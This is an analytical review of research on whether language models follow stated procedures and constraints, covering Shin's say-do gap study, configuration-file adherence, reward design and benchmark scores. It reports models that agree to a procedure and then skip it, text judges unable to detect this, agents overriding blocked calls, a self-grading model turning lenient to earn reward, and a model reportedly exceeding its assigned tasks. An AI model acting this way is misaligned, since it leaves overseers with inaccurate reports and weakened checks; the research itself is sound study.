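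Shin ran 2,031 sessions, mostly with six models. In the first experiment, a model had to check 50 files and could read them individually or in a batch. The table shows the percentage of files read individually under four versions of the prompt, with ten sessions per cell.

| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | Senior auditor | Deadline tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
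| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

Shin's headline claim, that all six models had a compliance rate of 0% by default, comes from the first column. But the paper describes that prompt only as "check these files". The zeros show disobedience only if the prompt also told the models to read files individually, because otherwise a batch call broke no instruction. Such an instruction would fit Shin's report that the models verbally agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of these sessions. The other columns don't settle whether the prompt included it. Mentioning a deadline raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 0% to 100%, even though a deadline gives little reason to read files one at a time.

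When the prompt explicitly banned batch reading, the average rate was about 66%. Claude Sonnet 4, Shin's main example of a model that agrees and then doesn't comply, read every file individually, while GPT-4o read none that way. An explicit process instruction can therefore fail completely in one model and work perfectly in another. All six models are old, so the rates are out of date.

Inability doesn't seem to be the main cause of noncompliance. After a single correction, the models complied in all 30 sessions that used the default prompt. Removing the batch tool raised the average compliance rate from 0% to 74.7%, although the models then had little choice but to read files individually or skip them.

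Compliance also varied widely between kinds of task:

| Procedure | Average compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0 |
| Find and mask personal data before analysis | 4 |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20 |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63 |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97 |

The 4% compliance rate for masking personal data is better evidence of disobedience than the 0% for reading files, because the procedure was explicit and the model had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Shin attributes the pattern to training on human preferences, which rewards written reasons but not the order of steps. That is plausible, but Shin didn't measure rewards, and giving reasons may just be closer to the models' default behavior. Shin also claims that models skip precisely the procedures that the law requires, but the paper lists audit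 trails as legally required, and they had the highest compliance rate.

Shin defines a measure of task accuracy, the share of planted errors that a model finds, but reports no results for it. The study therefore can't show whether models that skipped the procedure still finished the task.

### What the final message reveals

Shin argues that nobody can reliably detect this failure from a model's text. The basic point is sound. If the assistant writes "I read every file and fixed the bug" whether or not it read every file, a judge who sees only that sentence has to give both runs the same verdict.

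The formal argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $B$ be what the agent did, $Y$ its text, and $f(Y)$ a judge's verdict based only on that text. Then

$$I(B; f(Y)) \le I(B; Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The verdict can't contain more information about the behaviour than the text does. But this doesn't mean that the text contains none. An assistant that describes a detail from each of the six files has given some evidence that it opened them. Shin reaches zero information by considering only the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict, and then assuming that this part is independent of the text. The result is close to its own assumption.

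In Shin's test, nine people classified 29 sessions from the text alone, and by majority vote they identified none of the 15 compliant ones. Language-model judges did better, averaging 40% to 53% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three categories. The text therefore seems to have contained some information about compliance, though far less than the tool-call log.

### Instructions kept in a project file

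Developers often put standing instructions in a file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested which features of such files affect whether the agent follows an instruction, using 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction was to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". It constrains the form of the code rather than the order of the work, but the agent has to keep following it throughout a long task. Without the instruction, the agent wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions.

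The table shows the percentage of functions with the comment in the main tests, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Feature of the file | Levels | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the instruction | Five positions, top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradicting instruction in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

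None of these features had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, the data favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1. The evidence against an effect is weaker for position and the number of files, where differences of up to about 6 points remain possible. Much longer files might give different results.

The coding task mattered far more. Compliance ranged from 45.1% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar to 84.4% when it wrote a button. Each additional function in a session also lowered the odds of compliance by an average of 5.6%, so an agent that started at 75% would be at about 56% after 15 more functions. McMillan noticed this trend only while analysing the data. It varied between tasks, and one of the three longer ones showed no steady decline. Agents typically first omitted the comment at the fourth function, and often resumed writing it afterwards.

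McMillan's comparison with correctness uses single runs, whereas the correlation in *AgentLTL* is across cells. The share of functions with the comment had a correlation of only 0.10 with the share of tests passed, and no detectable relationship remained after McMillan controlled for the task. This is unsurprising, since the comment has no effect on how the code works. A procedure such as reading files before editing them might relate to correctness differently.

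### Rewards for passing the tests

If training rewards an agent only for passing the tests, the agent gets the same reward whether it reads two files or all six, so nothing teaches it to read the other four. The same is true of rewards for a final answer. If the agent has a limited number of tool calls, reading every file also makes it more likely to run out before it finishes, so the reward may favour skipping those four.

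Shin presents a theorem that a gap between words and actions is inevitable when the reward depends only on text. The proof shows that such a reward is the same for different actions behind the same message. To conclude that a gap will appear, Shin also has to assume that models will take the shortcut. That is plausible when the shortcut takes less effort, but it doesn't follow from the reward alone. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after it failed to follow instructions and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

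Developers who have the trace can directly reward a model for following the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that was half compliance score, a quarter correctness and a quarter similarity to the correct trace. On their benchmark, compliance rose from 56.2% to 77.5% and accuracy from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. They didn't train a version on correctness alone, so it is unclear how much the compliance reward contributed. In their tasks, following the procedure is also how the model gets the answer, so the two rewards rarely conflict. They would conflict more in the billing example, where the assistant can fix the bug without opening four of the files.

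### Forgotten, judged irrelevant or traded away

An agent that can follow a procedure may skip it for several reasons. It may have *forgotten* the instruction, meaning the instruction no longer affects its choices. It may have *judged it irrelevant*, for example because the four unread files seem unrelated to rounding. Or it may have *given it up to finish the task*, for example because it was about to run out of tool calls. The trace would be the same in each case, with two files read and one edited.

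Changing the conditions could help separate these reasons. A reminder just before the edit should help most if the agent forgot the rule. Stating that the rule covers even files that seem unrelated should help if the agent judged it irrelevant. Allowing more tool calls should help if the agent broke the rule to save calls. Shin's corrections don't distinguish between the reasons, because each one reminds the model of the instruction, signals that it matters and gives the model another attempt.

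Forgetting doesn't fully explain the decline in compliance that McMillan found. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, compliance in component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the 16th to 23rd, but it stayed high throughout in page and layout files. If the instruction had simply stopped affecting the agent, compliance should have fallen in every kind of file. The agent may have treated the comment as unnecessary in components, or those functions may differ in some other way.

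Evidence that models deliberately sacrifice the procedure to finish the task is weak. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, a model could override a warning by repeating the blocked call, but models did so in only about 2% of cases. But the models may not have known that repeating the call would work, and one of the weaker models, Gemma-4-26B, triggered most of the warnings. Shin's deadline prompt is the closest test of whether pressure makes models sacrifice the procedure, and all six models read more files individually under it than under the default prompt.

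## Whether the gap is a structural limit

People who call the gap between correctness and compliance "structural" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | No transformer could reliably be both correct and compliant | One transformer that reliably does both in the same response, on new prompts |
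| Trade-off | Present training methods always raise one at the expense of the other | One training run that raises both, or raises one and leaves the other alone |
| Neglect | The models tested had training that put little weight on one of the two | Training that rewards both in the same response and still leaves a wide gap |

The failure of many models wouldn't prove that transformers can't close the gap, because the next model might succeed. Proof would take a mathematical argument about the architecture. The claim must also fix the number of constraints, since any model that occasionally slips will break at least one on a long enough list. Explaining the gap by developers' neglect is hardly a structural claim, but if most developers neglect the same thing, the gap can look like a property of the architecture.

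### The case for a limit

The gap may be a structural limit because a model uses the same parameters for every response, so training it for one purpose can change how it does everything else. Its attention is also finite, so weight given to the problem is unavailable for the constraint. In experiments, models got worse at mathematics when training rewarded only following constraints. Attempts to prevent that loss have preserved only part of what the models could do before.

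Shared parameters can help as well as interfere, as when Math-RLVR raised average compliance on IFEval. Until an experiment shows which effect is larger, the fact that parameters are shared is not evidence for any one of the three claims over the others.

Finite attention is the only part of the argument that concerns the architecture, so only it could support the claim that the gap can't be closed. But a model can get around the limit on how sharply a head attends by restating the constraint just before it answers. The limit also matters little for short problems with short answers, and models fail on those too.

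Even before RLVR, some of Qwen3-8B-Base's responses to MathIF prompts were both correct and compliant, so the architecture doesn't rule out doing both on prompts of that kind. The model doesn't do both reliably, but no published argument shows that transformers can't learn to.

The loss of mathematical ability under IF-RLVR is as consistent with training that neglected mathematical reasoning as with a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. The verifier gave full reward to responses with no derivation, and the model learned to skip derivations.

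The failed remedies have the same weakness. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* tried a penalty on change, a few worked solutions beforehand, and *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. The student was the model before RLVR. When the teacher was the version from step 100 of IF-RLVR training, the student's average success on MATH-500 problems fell from 34.3% to 8.8% in 50 steps of distillation.

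Teachers from earlier in training did less damage. Among those from steps 20, 40, 60 and 80, the step-40 teacher produced the student with the best IFEval score, 81.4%. Only the step-20 teacher improved its student's mathematics, by 0.9 points. No single teacher was best for both, as a trade-off would predict, but every teacher had been trained with a reward that ignored correctness. None of the remedies rewarded correct answers during the constraint training, so their partial failure shows that it is hard to protect a skill while rewarding something else, not that a model can't learn both.

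### Training that improves compliance without losing mathematics

Three studies report large gains in compliance with little or no loss in reasoning. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) mixed constraint prompts with mathematics and science problems. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used no mathematics and replaced the constraint verifier with a checklist. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained in two stages, one for constraints that need judgement and one for those a program can check. The table gives percentages before and after training, but the IFEval scores aren't comparable between studies.

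| Study | Starting model | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 to 71.7 | AIME 2024: 51.2 to 49.9 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-R | 72.3 to 83.9 | AIME 2024: 8.9 to 8.2 |
| Dash and colleagues, checklist | Command R7B | 73.9 to 85.0 | AIME 2024: 35.7 to 40.0 |
| Dash and colleagues, constraint program | Command R7B | 73.9 to 88.9 | AIME 2024: 35.7 to 36.8 |
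| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 to 88.7 | GSM8K: 91.6 to 91.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Tulu3-8B-SFT | 70.7 to 91.1 | GSM8K: 78.7 to 81.3 |

Ren and colleagues trained four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 4,501 mathematics problems, 1,929 science questions and about 13,600 prompts with one to five constraints each. A response to a constraint prompt earned its average score over the constraints, and an answer to a reasoning problem earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They call the method self-supervised because they trained a classifier on the model's own responses to score constraints that no program can check. Responses written with the constraint in the prompt served as positive examples, and responses written without it served as negative examples.

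R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 52.0 on six reasoning benchmarks both before and after training, but its scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME fell slightly, as did those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-R. Each drop is less than one problem out of 30, so chance could explain it. But the training data included mathematics, which should have raised these scores. Ren and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a run trained on the reasoning problems alone, which would show whether the constraint prompts reduced the improvement, and by how much.

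The checklist experiment is more surprising because its reward-based training used no mathematics problems. Dash and colleagues started from Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and code. They then trained it on 56,339 prompts with IFEval's types of constraint. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no requirements, a second language model judged each item, and the reward was based on the share that passed. MATH500 scores rose by 2.0 points with a 20-billion-parameter judge and 2.6 with a 120-billion-parameter one. AIME 2024 scores rose by 3.7 and 4.3 points, respectively.

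These gains are only 10 to 13 problems out of 500 and just over one out of 30. Dash and colleagues also tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting. The evidence that performance didn't drop is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved.

The reference run with the rule-based constraint program may be the more important result here. It used ordinary IF-RLVR, the method that made Qwen3-8B-Base much worse at mathematics, yet Command R7B gained 15 points on IFEval and kept its mathematics scores. A likely reason is that Command R7B had already been fine-tuned. NVIDIA's models, which had also learned to reason at length, likewise lost little or no mathematical ability under constraint training.

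A checklist may also keep a model from neglecting the answer, which a constraint program can't do. For the pencil prompt, the checklist could include "states how many pencils Mia has left", so three bullets that each contain only "pencils" wouldn't earn full marks. That would fit the higher MATH500 score under the checklist reward (90.2%, against 87.8% with the program), although a difference of 12 problems could be luck.

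Hong and colleagues used 31,088 instructions, 70% of them in Chinese, with an average of 7.8 constraints each. In the first stage, the model learned to prefer a response that followed every constraint over three others that omitted or reversed the subjective ones, such as an encouraging tone. The second stage was RLVR, which rewarded the model for the share of checkable constraints it satisfied. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied every constraint on 44.2% of IFBench prompts, up from 24.4%, and Tulu3-8B-SFT did so on 50.3%, up from 22.1%. DPO on the same data reached only 35.2% and 32.9%.

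Hong and colleagues found that scores held steady or rose on GSM8K, two other tests of knowledge and reasoning, and a test of conversation, and they conclude that their method doesn't sacrifice response quality to satisfy the checkers. These tests aren't designed to include constraints like those in the training data, so they could miss a loss of quality that appears only in answers to constrained requests, as may have happened with Olmo 3. Each of Hong and colleagues' results comes from a single run.

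The word "always" in the trade-off claim is therefore false. Magistral, trained on mathematics and programming, is a counterexample from the other direction.

A weaker trade-off between correctness and instruction following could still exist. A model that starts out mediocre at both can improve at both, even if a model near the best achievable level would have to lose some of one to gain more of the other. To test this, researchers would have to compare balanced training with specialised training, using the same starting model and the same number of steps. Dash and colleagues' comparison of two rewards comes closest to this test. The constraint program produced the higher IFEval score, and the checklist produced the higher mathematics scores. But both rewards came from instruction prompts, and the differences in mathematics are small.

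### Two separate scores again

None of these three studies reports joint success. They measured compliance on one set of prompts and correctness on another. For Command R7B, the scores would be enough to show an improvement if they carried over to mathematics problems with constraints attached. Joint success would have been at most 73.9% before training, and after training it would be at least

$$85.0\% + 90.2\% - 100\% = 75.2\%.$$

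Joint success would therefore have risen even in the worst case. This assumes that the rates carry over, which is doubtful because harder problems and added constraints can lower them. Testing the trained models on MathIF would show whether the assumption holds.

### How the leading models score

The best scores on IFBench are now far above the results of mid-2025, which were below 50%. In late 2026, Grok 4.3 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its overall index in June of that year because it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough, but still runs it on new releases.

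Only five weeks earlier, scores had varied widely between developers. Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, listed 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training for code and tool use. His comment is an informed impression rather than an experimental result, but it fits the explanation that the gap comes from neglect, since developers who care less about such constraints would get lower scores from equally capable models. Yoon and colleagues found that the models that complied most on IFBench gave worse answers, so a low score may also reflect a reasonable preference for a good answer over an odd constraint.

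Newer tests are closer to professional work. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write 75 tasks, such as staff schedules and business documents, with 1,559 criteria in total. Some constraints apply only under certain conditions, and others are unstated but follow from the situation. A language model judges each response against the task's criteria, and the response passes only if it meets all of them. In early June 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the time.

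The leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page has since listed 70.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 67.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the scoring rule is unchanged, the top score rose by 30 points within months, with no sign yet of a ceiling. With 19 criteria per task, and assuming failures are independent, that rise corresponds to meeting each criterion about 98.2% of the time, up from 95.3%. Agents score lower when the instructions are much longer. On a test of following a 100-page company handbook, Surge AI lists 52.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36.6% for Gemini 4 Argon.

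The same models are very good at solving problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. When one rate is that high, the joint success rate must be close to the other rate. If GPT-6 Astra's 98% and 70.8% both applied to the same prompts, its joint success rate would be between 68.8% and 70.8%.

The two rates come from different kinds of prompts. FrontierMath tests research mathematics but doesn't score whether a proof avoids a banned word, while the prompts that test constraints ask for things like a staff schedule. A hard problem with many constraints could lower both rates at once. Two results suggest that the loss would be smaller in stronger models. Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost no accuracy on average when asked for a file format, and the largest Qwen3.5 model followed instructions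 that conflicted with its usual behavior far more often than the smallest did. But neither result involved problems this hard.

ComplexConstraints scores a single response on everything the experts asked for, so a pass comes close to showing that the response is both correct and compliant. But correctness and compliance are hard to separate here. For example, a schedule that assigns pork preparation to someone whose religion forbids pork is incorrect and also breaks a constraint. High scores show that models can meet many demands at once, but not whether solving a hard problem makes them worse at following unrelated rules.

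### Rewarding both in one response

The most direct test of neglect would train the same starting model in four ways: with a reward for correct answers, with a reward for obeying constraints, with both rewards on separate prompts, and with a joint reward that requires both in the same response. If training on each skill alone reached 90% success but the joint reward stalled at 50% joint success, neglect would be a poor explanation for the gap. If the joint reward reached 80% or more, a structural limit would explain little of it.

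Such a reward may be common enough to learn from. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged a 9.4% rate of joint success on MathIF before RLVR. If every prompt had that rate, 55% of groups of eight responses and 96% of groups of 32 would contain at least one joint success. The actual shares would be lower because rates vary between prompts.

Partial credit gives more frequent feedback but a less precise target. If the reward is the average of the answer score and the constraint score, the four responses to the pencil prompt have advantages of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Training then reinforces the correct and compliant response but does not discourage the correct answer with commas. Rewarding only joint success gives the first response an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25.

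When Surge AI switched an agent's reward from pass or fail to a score for each criterion, the share of training tasks that gave any signal rose from 16.8% to 82.7%. Dash and colleagues prove that a checklist gives a better training signal than a single overall verdict under certain conditions, including that it gives little enough credit to incomplete responses.

Mehta and colleagues have come closest to a combined reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on expert criteria that cover both the substance of a response and its constraints. The share of criteria it met on held-out tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost the level of a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size. Its scores on two outside tests also rose, by 8.4 and 10.1 points. But all three evaluations concerned instruction following, so they don't show how the training affected its mathematics. The models in the other three training studies had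 at most 8 billion parameters. Developers of frontier models may already reward both in the same response, but no published experiment at that scale compares the alternatives.

### Repeated runs

Most of the changes in mathematics scores are small enough that a second training run could reverse them. If scores from runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Only the AIME 2024 gains from checklist training are larger than that, and the AIME has very few problems. Averaging eight runs of each recipe would reduce that standard deviation to 1 point. Sampling many responses from one trained model, as *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* does, measures that model more precisely but doesn't show how a new run would turn out.

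The large gains in compliance don't have this problem. More runs are needed mainly to find out whether better compliance slightly lowers mathematical performance, leaves it unchanged or improves it.

### Constraints that no program can check

Training on tone, relevance or unstated requirements depends on judges, and judges make mistakes. Dash and colleagues could measure how often because a program could correctly check their constraints. Their larger judge recognised 86% of satisfied constraints but approved 29% of broken ones. Judges may be better at recognising tone than at counting words, but no program can check their verdicts on tone.

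The problem is worse when a model judges itself. In one of Dash and colleagues' runs, the same network wrote the responses and graded them. It could earn more reward by becoming a more lenient judge, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. Adding labelled examples, repeated votes and a penalty for approving failed responses prevented the collapse, but the score rose only to 77.0%.

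Mehta and colleagues try to prevent such errors before training. For each criterion, an expert marks a response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the verdict should change and checks that it does. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation, so the expert had to define alliteration more narrowly. Surge AI also compared responses from before and after training and found no systematic decline in quality. This evidence is useful, but the criteria took experts a lot of work, and reading samples can miss a gradual change. Without a program like the one that exposed the fall on IFEval, researchers could not distinguish a judge that became more lenient during training from a model that became more obedient.
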